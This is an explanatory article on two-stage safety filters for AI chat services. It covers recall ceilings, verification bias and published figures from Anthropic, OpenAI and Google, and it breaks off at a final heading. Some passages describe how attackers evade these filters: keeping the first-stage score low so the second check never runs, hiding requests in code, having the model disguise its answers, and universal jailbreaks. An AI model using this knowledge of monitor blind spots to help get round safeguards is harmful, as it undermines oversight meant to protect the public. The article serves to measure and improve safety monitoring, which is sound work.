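# Missed harms in two-stage safety filters: what the second stage never sees, and how to measure it

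## What a two-stage filter is, and what its second stage never sees

A two-stage filter is a safety system that looks for rare harmful items in a large stream. A cheap checker scores every item, and a stronger, more expensive checker (a larger AI model or a human reviewer) examines only the items that the cheap one flagged. Companies that offer AI chat models use such filters to stop people from extracting harmful information, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described screening their traffic this way. Engineers call this a cascade, because each later stage receives only what the stage before it flagged. If the cheap checker fails to flag a harmful item, the item goes through without a second check, and the system's records show nothing unusual about it.

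### One exchange, from score to verdict

In a chat service, the item is usually an exchange, meaning a user's prompt and the model's reply. The first stage gives each exchange a score, which is higher the more likely the exchange seems to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the first stage escalates the exchange (sends it to the second stage). Otherwise the exchange joins the passed traffic and the user gets the reply. The second stage either clears an escalated exchange or upholds the flag, in which case the system refuses to answer.

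*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this kind at Anthropic. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum over numbers that the chat model already computes as it writes. The probe runs throughout the reply, so an exchange can cross the threshold halfway through an answer. The second stage is a separate language model trained for the task, which runs only if the probe's score crosses the threshold. The final score for an escalated exchange gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the language model a weight of 0.45.

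*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a variant with two thresholds. The filter labels an input harmful if its probe score is at or above the upper threshold, and harmless if the score is at or below the lower one. It sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model.

### Why operators build cascades

Cost is the obvious reason. Checking every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, as Kramár and colleagues point out. A probe takes far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

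The other reason is that a second stage reduces refusals of harmless requests. Because a first-stage flag only sends a request to the second stage, the operator can set the threshold low, even if the first stage then flags a lot of innocent traffic. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues escalated about 5.5% of traffic, all of which would have been refused if every flag had meant a refusal. The whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one refusal for every 110 escalations.

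The design is older than chatbots and was used in face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that had to examine tens of thousands of small windows in each image, nearly all of them without a face. It ran 38 classifiers in sequence, and a window rejected by any classifier went no further. The detector evaluated only about ten of its 6,061 features (simple comparisons of light and dark rectangles) on the average window, because the first stage or two rejected most windows.

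That speed depends on the early stages rarely rejecting a face. Viola and Jones showed that a classifier with just two features could keep every face in their validation set while letting through 40% of the non-faces. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, calls such a classifier a "pre-filter" and describes the detection rate of the first few stages as critically important.

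The face detector's designers had an easier job than a safety team for two reasons. They could count the faces the detector missed, because people had labelled all 507 faces in the test images. Faces also don't change to evade the detector's first two features, whereas people who want forbidden help from a chatbot rewrite their prompts to evade its filter.

### The terms, in one worked example

In an invented example, a service handles 10,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage escalates 500,000 exchanges, including 900 of the harmful ones, and the second stage catches 855 of those 900. Though the example is invented, its escalation rate is close to the one Anthropic's researchers published.

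| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that is harmful | 1,000 of 10,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Escalation rate | Share of all traffic that the first stage escalates | 500,000 of 10,000,000, or 5% |
| First-stage recall | Share of harmful items that the first stage escalates | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| First-stage false positive rate | Share of harmless items that the first stage escalates | 499,100 of 9,999,000, or 4.99% |
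| Second-stage recall on escalated harmful items | Share of the harmful items reaching the second stage that it catches | 855 of 900, or 95% |
| Cascade recall | Share of all harmful items that the whole system catches | 855 of 1,000, or 85.5% |
| Leak | A harmful item in the passed traffic | 100 of them |
| Leak rate | Share of passed traffic that is harmful | 100 of 9,500,000, or 1 in 95,000 |

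Medical statisticians, who have studied sequential tests for decades, call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false positive rate "specificity". Lowering the first-stage threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, and never lowers either, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

The cascade misses 145 harmful exchanges a day. The second stage examines 45 of them and wrongly clears them. These are among 500,000 escalated exchanges, each with a second-stage verdict attached, which a more careful reviewer could recheck. The other 100 never reach the second stage. They are among 9,500,000 passed exchanges, and someone reading those at random would read 95,000 on average for each harmful one found, compared with about 556 in the escalated pool.

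### Why first-stage recall is a ceiling

The 85.5% follows from a short piece of probability. Write H for "the exchange is harmful", E for "the first stage escalates it" and C for "the second stage upholds the flag". The cascade catches a harmful exchange only when both E and C happen, so

P(E and C | H) = P(E | H) × P(C | E and H).

Cascade recall equals first-stage recall multiplied by second-stage recall on the harmful items that the first stage escalated. Here that is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the two stages tend to make the same mistakes.

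The second factor can't be more than 1, so cascade recall can't exceed first-stage recall. With a perfect second stage, the system in the example would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, 45 more than before. No improvement to the second stage could catch the other 100. Each additional stage can lower recall further. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the harmful items reaching them would together keep only about 90%.

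Viola and Jones ran into this ceiling when they plotted their detector's performance. As they gradually loosened the last stage's threshold, detection rose only until it matched that of the cascade with the last stage removed. To detect more faces, they had to loosen the stage before it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, make the same point about patients. A sick patient whose insensitive first test comes back negative never gets the second test, however good that test is.

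More elaborate cascades still have a ceiling on the share of harmful items they can catch, though it may differ slightly. Blending the probe's score into the final verdict, as Anthropic's researchers do, can improve decisions about escalated exchanges but doesn't affect the ones the probe passed. With two thresholds, the probe catches some harmful items on its own, and the ceiling becomes the share of harmful items that score above the lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues reported a cascade of this kind that missed fewer attacks than its language model did alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time, because the probe flagged some attacks that the language model would have cleared. The cascade still missed attacks that scored below the lower threshold.

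When someone reports a filter's overall recall as the product of its two stages' recalls, a reader should check how the second recall was measured. Developers often test a strong checker by itself, on a set that includes every kind of harmful item, and 95% recall on that set doesn't mean 95% recall on the harmful items that the first stage escalates. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) multiply standalone recalls in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, but only under the assumption that the two tests err independently given the patient's true condition.

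*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, the second is more sensitive among the first one's positives and less sensitive among its negatives. Standalone recalls of 90% and 95% therefore don't determine the cascade's recall, which could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two recalls or fall below their sum minus 100%, a lower bound that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* takes from the biostatistician Margaret Pepe.

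The same dependence makes it harder to estimate how many of the 100 leaks the second stage would have caught. The number would be 95 if the two stages' errors were independent, but lower if the language model tends to miss the same harmful exchanges as the probe. The cascade's ordinary operation can't show how much lower, because the second stage never sees the leaks.

### Two checkers that both see everything

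If the same two checkers instead each read all 10,000,000 exchanges, and the system refuses whenever either one raises a flag, a harmful exchange escapes only if both miss it. The first checker still flags 900 harmful exchanges, and the second flags x of the remaining 100, so the pair catches 900 + x. If the second checker is as good on those 100 as it was on the other 900, x is 95 and the pair catches 99.5% of the harm. If it misses everything the first one missed, x is zero and the pair catches 90%, the same as the first checker alone.

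A small medical example from Fanshawe and colleagues shows how far recall can fall below what independent errors would give. Patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and the first test caught nine cancers out of ten. If the errors were independent, counting a positive result on either test should have raised recall to 99%. It stayed at 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are far too few to measure the size of the effect (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%), and repeating an identical test is close to the worst case. Checkers of different kinds should do better. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other.

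With the first checker set as it is in the example, the either-flag design would refuse at least 500,000 exchanges a day, 499,100 of them harmless. No operator would run it that way. An operator who lets a single flag trigger a refusal has to set both thresholds much higher, which lowers each checker's recall. The comparison above holds the thresholds fixed, so it makes the either-flag design look better than it would be in practice. It still shows correctly where each design fails.

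It also combines two choices that Böttcher and colleagues keep separate. The first is whether to test in parallel, where every item gets both tests, or in series, where the first result decides whether the second test happens. The second is the rule for combining results, which may require both tests to be positive for a positive verdict, or just one. Slovenia's national COVID-19 antibody survey, one of their examples, ran two tests in parallel and still required both to be positive. For a given rule, series and parallel testing give the same recall and false positive rate. The table applies this to the running example, with refusal as the positive verdict.

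| Design | Exchanges the strong checker examines | Flags needed for a refusal | Harmful exchanges caught, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 500,000 | Both | 855 |
| Both examine everything | 10,000,000 | Both | 855 |
| Both examine everything | 10,000,000 | Either | 900 to 1,000 |
| Strong checker alone | 10,000,000 | Its own | 855 to 955 |

The setups in the top two rows catch exactly the same exchanges. The rule that both checkers must flag an exchange limits what they can catch, and running the strong checker on everything does not raise that limit while the rule stands. The extra 9,500,000 checks would give the operator the strong checker's result for every exchange the first checker passed, so the operator could count the disagreements. A cascade saves money by skipping those checks.

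Running the checkers in series saves almost nothing under the either-flag rule. The strong checker could skip the 500,000 exchanges already flagged, but it would still have to examine the other 9,500,000. When harm is rare and the strong checker is the main expense, large savings require the both-must-flag rule, under which the filter can catch no more harms than the first stage flags.

### What "two layers" can mean

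People describe both designs as "two layers of protection", and a single paper can contain both. The older Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues set out to replace had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Either could block an exchange, so attackers had to get past both. They scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking computer code to evade the prompt classifier and, where necessary, told the model to disguise its answer so that the reply classifier would miss it. In the newer cascade, the second classifier sees only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never faces it.

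Even so, paid attackers in the same paper found serious holes in the cascade at less than a third of the rate they did in the older pair. The authors attribute much of the improvement to classifiers that read each reply alongside its prompt. A better first stage can more than make up for a less forgiving layout, but the layout determines how to calculate the overall miss rate. If one layer catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the other 95%, and they are independent, both see everything and either can refuse, then multiplying the miss rates (10% by 5%) correctly gives 0.5% getting through. People told only the two catch rates will naturally do the same calculation for a cascade, but in the running example 14.5% gets through, twenty-nine times as much.

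## Two-stage filters in use, and what their published figures measure

Much of what outsiders know about cascades in AI services comes from research papers and system cards published by the companies that run them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. The companies' figures measure different things on different data, even when they look comparable. To judge how much harm gets past a filter, a reader needs to know what traffic the first stage escalates and how much, what data the developer used for each figure, and whether anyone has examined the traffic it doesn't escalate.

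### ChatGPT agent: sorting by topic first

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as capable of doing so and added a two-tier monitor. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering), which places the reply in a taxonomy of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. The monitor scans user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

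This first stage screens messages by topic, not harm, so it should escalate a student's question about photosynthesis but not a request for help robbing a bank. OpenAI tested each stage separately.

| Tier | What it has to tell apart | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from everything else | Prompts and replies representative of live traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
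| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help and risky dual-use help from other biology | Deliberately hard examples, with labels from biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. The classifier's precision was 0.737, so about 26 of every 100 test items it escalated were not about biology. OpenAI accepted these false positives to get high recall, choosing a threshold that catches at least 95% of biology content.

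OpenAI's account of the safeguards gives no escalation rate, but we can estimate one from the classifier's recall (96.0%) and precision (73.7%) in terms of *b*, the share of traffic that concerns biology. The classifier correctly escalates 0.960*b* of all traffic. This is 73.7% of everything it escalates, so it escalates 0.960*b* / 0.737, or about 1.3*b*, in total. If 4% of the agent's traffic concerned biology, the reasoning model would see about 5.2% of all traffic. The calculation assumes that biology was as common in the test set as it is in live traffic, and OpenAI has not published *b*.

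### Why 0.960 × 0.838 is not the cascade's recall

A cascade's recall is the first stage's recall on harmful items multiplied by the second stage's recall on the harmful items that the first stage escalated. OpenAI's two figures are not both recalls of harmful items, and the second was not measured on harmful items that the first stage had escalated. Their product, about 80%, therefore does not show what share of dangerous biology exchanges the monitor catches.

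The 0.960 figure is the classifier's recall of biology content. If 10,000 exchanges concern biology, the classifier escalates 9,600 and passes 400. If ten of the 10,000 are harmful, all ten could be among the 9,600 or all ten among the 400. A classifier with 0.960 recall of biology could therefore have anywhere from 0% to 100% recall of harmful exchanges. Its recall of harmful exchanges is probably near 100% when requests are openly worded, since a plain request for help with a pathogen is clearly about biology, but it could be much lower when people disguise what they want.

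The test labels were synthetic, which presumably means that a model, rather than a person, labelled the items as biology or not. If so, a disguised request that both the labelling model and the classifier missed would count as a correct pass.

The 0.838 comes from a different kind of test set, which OpenAI built partly from borderline cases and partly from successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The reasoning monitor should do better than 0.838 on ordinary harmful requests, but the test doesn't measure whether it does better or worse on the harmful requests that the topic classifier escalates. Multiplying the two figures combines recall on a common, fairly easy category with recall on a rare, hard one, so the cascade's true recall could be higher or lower than the product.

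Sorting by topic makes a filter easier to measure. Biology is common enough in ordinary traffic that a developer can collect thousands of examples and set the threshold with some confidence, but genuine requests for weapons help are too rare for that. The resulting figure is a reliable measure of how well the filter detects biology, and only an indirect measure of how well it detects requests for weapons help.

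In the same card, OpenAI writes that anyone seeking hazardous content would have to bypass the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection". This overstates the attacker's task in a cascade, because beating the topic classifier is enough to avoid the reasoning monitor. The refusals provide much of the protection. In a test of the model by itself, it responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it) with biosafety-relevant doctorates. OpenAI needs the monitor for the other 12.1%.

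A long task with many messages and tool calls gives the topic classifier many chances to detect biology, so it could miss a fair number of individual messages and still escalate most harmful conversations. Repeated scanning helps much less if the whole conversation uses the same disguise.

Outside testers did find misses. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which beat some but not all of the defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, or universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without much redesign. All seven worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them. These findings prove that the early system let some attacks through, but they don't measure how often it did.

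### The newer OpenAI cards give one figure for the whole cascade

OpenAI has kept the two tiers but changed what it reports about them. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI describes a first tier that looks for cybersecurity content as well as biology and chemistry. For Sol and Terra, this tier includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and updated versions of the older topic classifiers. If any classifier flags the content, the content goes to the reasoning model.

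This is an either-flag rule inside the first stage, where a false alarm leads to an extra check rather than a refusal. If thresholds stay fixed, adding a classifier can raise first-stage recall but not lower it, and any increase raises the maximum share of harms the cascade can catch. In addition to escalating by topic, OpenAI has added classifiers for higher-risk uses that look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one of them fires, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether it should continue.

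OpenAI no longer publishes a recall for each tier here. It reports end-to-end recall for the whole cascade on a hard test set, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but no precision. End-to-end recall is the right quantity, and reporting it directly means readers don't have to multiply figures that can't validly be combined. But a single figure doesn't show which tier is responsible for the misses. The cascade missed 19.4% of the harmful cybersecurity items in the test. A better reasoning model could catch only the missed items that the topic classifiers escalated to it, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

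OpenAI's card reports recall separately for prompts and for the model's replies, in addition to the overall figures. The separate figures give a clue about how the misses cluster.

| Area | Prompts | Replies | Overall | Overall, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that "overall" counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the reply, and that all the figures cover the same conversations. OpenAI doesn't state either explicitly. On those assumptions, the monitor missed 25.1% of cybersecurity prompts and 20.2% of replies. If these misses were independent, the monitor would have missed both in about 5% of conversations, but it missed both in 19.4%. A second check adds little when the same filter tends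 to miss both the prompt and the reply, and here checking prompts as well as replies raised the share of conversations caught by less than one percentage point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers, and OpenAI again presents the results as the system's end-to-end performance. Both cards mention the reasoning monitor's own performance in offline tests, but OpenAI says only that it is comparable to GPT-5.5 and gives no figure.

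The Astra card also shows how much such results depend on who writes the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave OpenAI's safeguarded models requests that it had decided they should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them and Astra 82.9%. Sol's figure is far below the monitor's 94.8% recall in OpenAI's own biology test, even though SecureBio counted answers in which the model politely avoided the question as well as outright blocks. Part of the gap probably comes from different views of what a model should refuse, and SecureBio noted that the answers it counted as failures varied a lot in risk. Both figures may be accurate, but neither is the share of harmful biology requests that the system stops in live use.

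OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure counts blocks, which can rise tenfold because a filter catches more harm, because it stops more harmless work, or because more people are attempting harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can create friction for benign users. We can't calculate recall from the number of blocks without an estimate of total harmful activity.

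OpenAI argues that some misses are tolerable because someone trying to build a weapon would probably need tailored help at many separate steps. It therefore worries less about one response getting past one layer than about universal jailbreaks. This argument would be very strong if misses were independent, since a user who needed 20 answers from a filter that misses 5% of requests would have almost no chance of getting all 20. But misses aren't independent with a universal jailbreak, because an attack that gets one request through will probably get the others through too. In that case, average recall on a test set matters less than how hard such an attack is to find.

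The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to launch, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers knew much more about the monitor than a real attacker would, including the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks they reported. For Astra, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which it then mitigated. The private testers in that round could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so OpenAI has some evidence about which stage fails under attack, although the system cards omit it.

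### Anthropic's two cascades

Anthropic's first stage scores exchanges for harm rather than topic. Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades. The earlier one guarded Claude Opus 4 and used language models for both stages, with the first-stage model about a third the size of the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If checking an exchange takes 1 unit of computation in the second stage and a third of a unit in the first, then 100 exchanges take about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second. Although the first stage is meant to take little computation, it accounted for about 77% of the total.

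The production design, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore replaces the small language model with the linear probe, which reads activations the guarded model has already computed. This change and a lower escalation rate, about 5.5%, cut compute to roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

The 5.5% and the accompanying 0.05% refusal rate come from the December 2025 trial, which was a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, an operator runs a new filter on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Because the traffic is real, the trial is good evidence about the cost of running the filter and the burden on ordinary users, but it is no evidence about recall. The 0.05% includes harmful and harmless exchanges in unknown proportions, and a filter that missed every harmful exchange could have the same refusal rate. The earlier cascade refused 0.036% of production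 traffic, but comparing the two rates doesn't show which filter stopped more harm.

The only evidence on recall comes from attack data. The researchers set the first-stage threshold of the earlier cascade so that the first stage flagged "the vast majority" of examples in Anthropic's internal red-teaming collections. They give no exact figure, and the examples were attacks that the company already had on file.

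One published figure comes from a test of a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The probe worked alone, with a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic has a lower threshold, so it should miss even fewer attacks like these.

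The 98.6% figure is encouraging, but it isn't the probe's recall. The attack success rate over all attempts equals the probe's miss rate only if every attempt produced something harmful, and the researchers don't make clear whether every attempt did. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, which they warn may underestimate the attackers' success. Their collection of attacks was fixed, whereas real attackers see what the filter refuses and try something else, so the researchers also paid people to attack the complete systems.

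### Counting the attacks that worked

In these trials, participants looked for one strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a strategy got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries participants submitted.

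| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The ranges come from a standard calculation for counts of rare events (the Poisson distribution), not from the paper. The calculation treats each discovery as independent of the others. The ranges overlap almost completely. If the production cascade were as vulnerable as the first cascade, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. The single discovery is therefore almost no evidence that the production cascade is harder to break than the first.

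Even the comparison with the older pair of classifiers is weaker than the published rates make it appear. At the older system's rate, testers would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The counts alone don't establish that the production cascade is an improvement, but it probably is, because classifiers that read the reply together with the prompt also did better in the other two systems.

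Assuming independence also understates the uncertainty, because one skilled participant can find several related vulnerabilities and people learn from their failures. The trials also differed in more than their filters. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with marking guides, and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on more questions. The four systems also did not all guard the same model. Some of these changes helped or motivated the attackers, which should have made the cascades look worse than they otherwise would have, by an unknown amount.

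The query totals include only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The researchers set this rule to exclude people who were just using the free access. That is reasonable, but it makes the denominator depend on the behaviour of the filter under test. A participant whose attacks mostly got past the filter might fall below the threshold, and their queries would then be left out.

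Time to discovery doesn't rank the systems clearly either. The one vulnerability in the production cascade took 30 hours to find, while those in the first cascade took 33 hours on average. The researchers emphasise that the production cascade's 30 hours was the longest minimum time for any system, but the minimum of one discovery time tends to be longer than the minimum of five or thirteen, even if the systems are equally strong.

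The table also omits some successful attacks. In the paid trial of the first cascade, no single strategy produced answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. But the researchers report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The outcome therefore depended on who was attacking, so the production cascade's clean record over an estimated 1,736 hours of paid attempts deserves the same caution.

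All of these counts are also counts of strategies. One vulnerability could leak a single exchange in live use or ten thousand, depending on how many people learned of it. Dividing the counts by the number of queries usefully measures how much effort a break takes, but the result can't be converted into a leak rate or a recall.

### Google's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed a successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, but that deployment may not use the cascade they tested. Their cascade figures come from experiments on curated test sets. They tested only prompts and left replies for future work.

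In one configuration, the cascade sent about 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured this rate on a test collection they had assembled from attacks, harmless security questions and ordinary traffic. Attacks and near-attacks are much rarer in live traffic, so the share of uncertain cases there would probably be different, and the 8% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 5.5% escalation rate.

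Their main score needs unpacking as well. The researchers combined error rates from several test sets into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. An operator has good reason to weight errors that way, because almost all traffic is harmless and even a small false positive rate would disrupt many users. But it means that a filter can have a low overall error and still miss a lot. The probe they selected scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, while the shares of attacks missed looked like this:

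| Test set of attacks | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% |

These results are for each classifier acting alone. In a cascade, the probe can have a lower threshold for sending a prompt to the second stage, and would then miss fewer attacks than the middle column suggests. A single recall figure for a first stage can still mislead, because recall varies with the type of attack. This probe misses one in 41 known jailbreaks but more than two in five attacks from automated red-teaming. Its recall in service would depend on the mix of attacks people tried, which changes.

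Gemini 2.5 Flash is about twice as good as the probe on conversations that turn harmful over several turns, but in the cascade this advantage helps only with conversations the probe is uncertain about.

The researchers suspect that some test labels are wrong, which would explain part of the apparent misses. The error bars on their cascade results are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

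### What the developers report about passed traffic

None of the developers of the cascades described above estimates leaks in live traffic when reporting its filter's performance. Cunningham and colleagues give no estimate for the 94.5% of traffic that their probe passed, either in the main paper or in its appendices. OpenAI gives none in its account of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and it tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on a constructed set.

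The companies may have estimates that they don't publish. OpenAI publishes a summary of an internal safeguards report, and the summary leaves out details that could help attackers. Those details could reasonably include a figure for the filter's weakest area. But outsiders can't tell whether such a figure exists, so they can't give a company credit for it.

OpenAI describes several ways of finding misses after the fact. It scans conversations for accounts that may be breaking its rules, pays researchers for jailbreaks, watches social media, and looks for jailbreaks in live queries about biological risk. These methods can turn up misses, but OpenAI gives no count for any of them. If the search of live queries starts from those that some system has already recognised as biological, it will overlook the same disguised requests that the topic classifier let through.

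Some misses come from faults in the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in this software could work as effective jailbreaks, and they warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if the system around it fails. OpenAI lists the reliability of each tier of its agent monitor as above 99.9%, but doesn't define reliability. If this means that up to 0.1% of items might go unchecked, a service with 10,000,000 exchanges a day could leave 10,000 of them unchecked. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, as in the running example, random failures at that rate would let through about one harmful exchange a day. Failures that an attacker could trigger on purpose would be far more serious, and an average reliability figure doesn't show whether an attacker could trigger the failures.

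The figures that operators collect most easily, escalation and refusal rates, don't narrow the number of leaks much. At Anthropic's published rates, the probe in the same imaginary service would escalate 550,000 exchanges a day, and the system would refuse 5,000. Assume that 1,000 of those refusals are correct and that the second stage never wrongly clears a harmful exchange. The cascade then catches about 95% of the harm if the 9,450,000 passed exchanges contain 50 leaks, but only 10% if they contain 9,000. The escalation rate, the refusal rate and every second-stage verdict are the same in both cases. Even with 9,000 leaks, only about one passed exchange in 1,050 is a leak, so a reviewer who read 100 passed exchanges at random would most likely find none.

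## Why the filter's own records overstate what it catches

In normal operation, only escalated exchanges are labelled harmful or harmless, so first-stage recall calculated from those labels alone is always 100%. Medical researchers encountered a milder form of this error decades ago and have a correction for it, but it requires labels for some of the exchanges that the first stage passed.

### The two empty cells

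Suppose reviewers in the running example have corrected the second stage's mistakes, so every escalated exchange has the right label. The operator can then fill in the top row of this table and the totals on the right. The figures in brackets are true, but the operator doesn't know them.

| First-stage decision | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 900 | 499,100 | 500,000 |
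| Passed | ? (100) | ? (9,499,900) | 9,500,000 |

The operator can calculate the first stage's precision from the top row alone: 900 of the 500,000 escalated exchanges, or 0.18%, are harmful. Recall depends on both cells of the "Harmful" column, and the operator has only the upper one. The labels are therefore consistent with any first-stage recall from about 0.01%, if every passed exchange were a leak, to 100%, if none were. The lower extreme is absurd, but the labels don't rule it out.

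An operator who counts only labelled exchanges gets a catch rate of 900/900. Any filter would get a perfect score this way, even one that escalated only ten of 1,000 harmful exchanges.

The empty "Harmless" cell matters much less. Nearly all passed traffic is harmless, so the operator can estimate the first-stage false positive rate at about 5% without reading any passed traffic. If there were 10,000 leaks instead of 100, that rate would still round to 5.0%, but first-stage recall would fall from 90% to about 8%.

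### Verification bias in medical tests

Researchers measure a medical test's accuracy by comparing it with a more reliable reference test. The reference test is often invasive, such as a biopsy, so doctors mostly give it to patients who have already tested positive. Calculating the first test's accuracy from only the patients who had both tests distorts the result, a problem called verification bias. Begg and Greenes described the problem and a way to correct it in *Biometrics* in 1983.

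*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates this bias with an imaginary study of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. The test detects 80 of the sick and wrongly flags 90 of the healthy. Doctors give the reference test to all 170 people who tested positive but only 10% of the 830 who tested negative, and find two sick people in the negative group. If the researchers count only people who had the reference test, the first test's recall appears to be 98% (80 of 82 sick people), when it is actually 80% (80 of 100).

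Precision is 47% whether the researchers use everyone or only the people with a reference result, because doctors chose whom to check by the test result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that precision too becomes biased if the choice also depends on other information about the patient. The same would happen in a cascade if reviewers labelled only the escalated exchanges that looked interesting.

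In real studies the distortion can be much larger. Alonzo reanalyses a 2005 study in which Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues gave a heart ultrasound test to 487 patients with chest pain. Only 78 went on to have the reference test: 50 of the 80 who tested positive and 28 of the 407 who tested negative. Among those 78, the ultrasound had caught 43 of 58 cases of heart disease, or 74.1%. The Begg and Greenes correction reduces this to 24.0%. Fifteen of the 28 checked negatives had the disease, so if the other negatives were similar, the ultrasound missed about 218 cases.

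That assumption is doubtful because doctors rarely order an invasive test without a reason. The 28 were probably sicker than the other 379, so the ultrasound's true recall was probably higher than 24%. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that avoids the assumption by trying every possible number of sick people among the unchecked patients. For these figures, it gives a recall between about 10% and 83%.

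*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised. Trained investigators can therefore miss this bias, though the figure is too old to show how common the mistake is now.

The heart researchers could extrapolate from reference results for 7% of the patients who tested negative, but the operator of a two-stage filter has no labels for the content its first stage clears.

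### Selective labels and the better filter that looks worse

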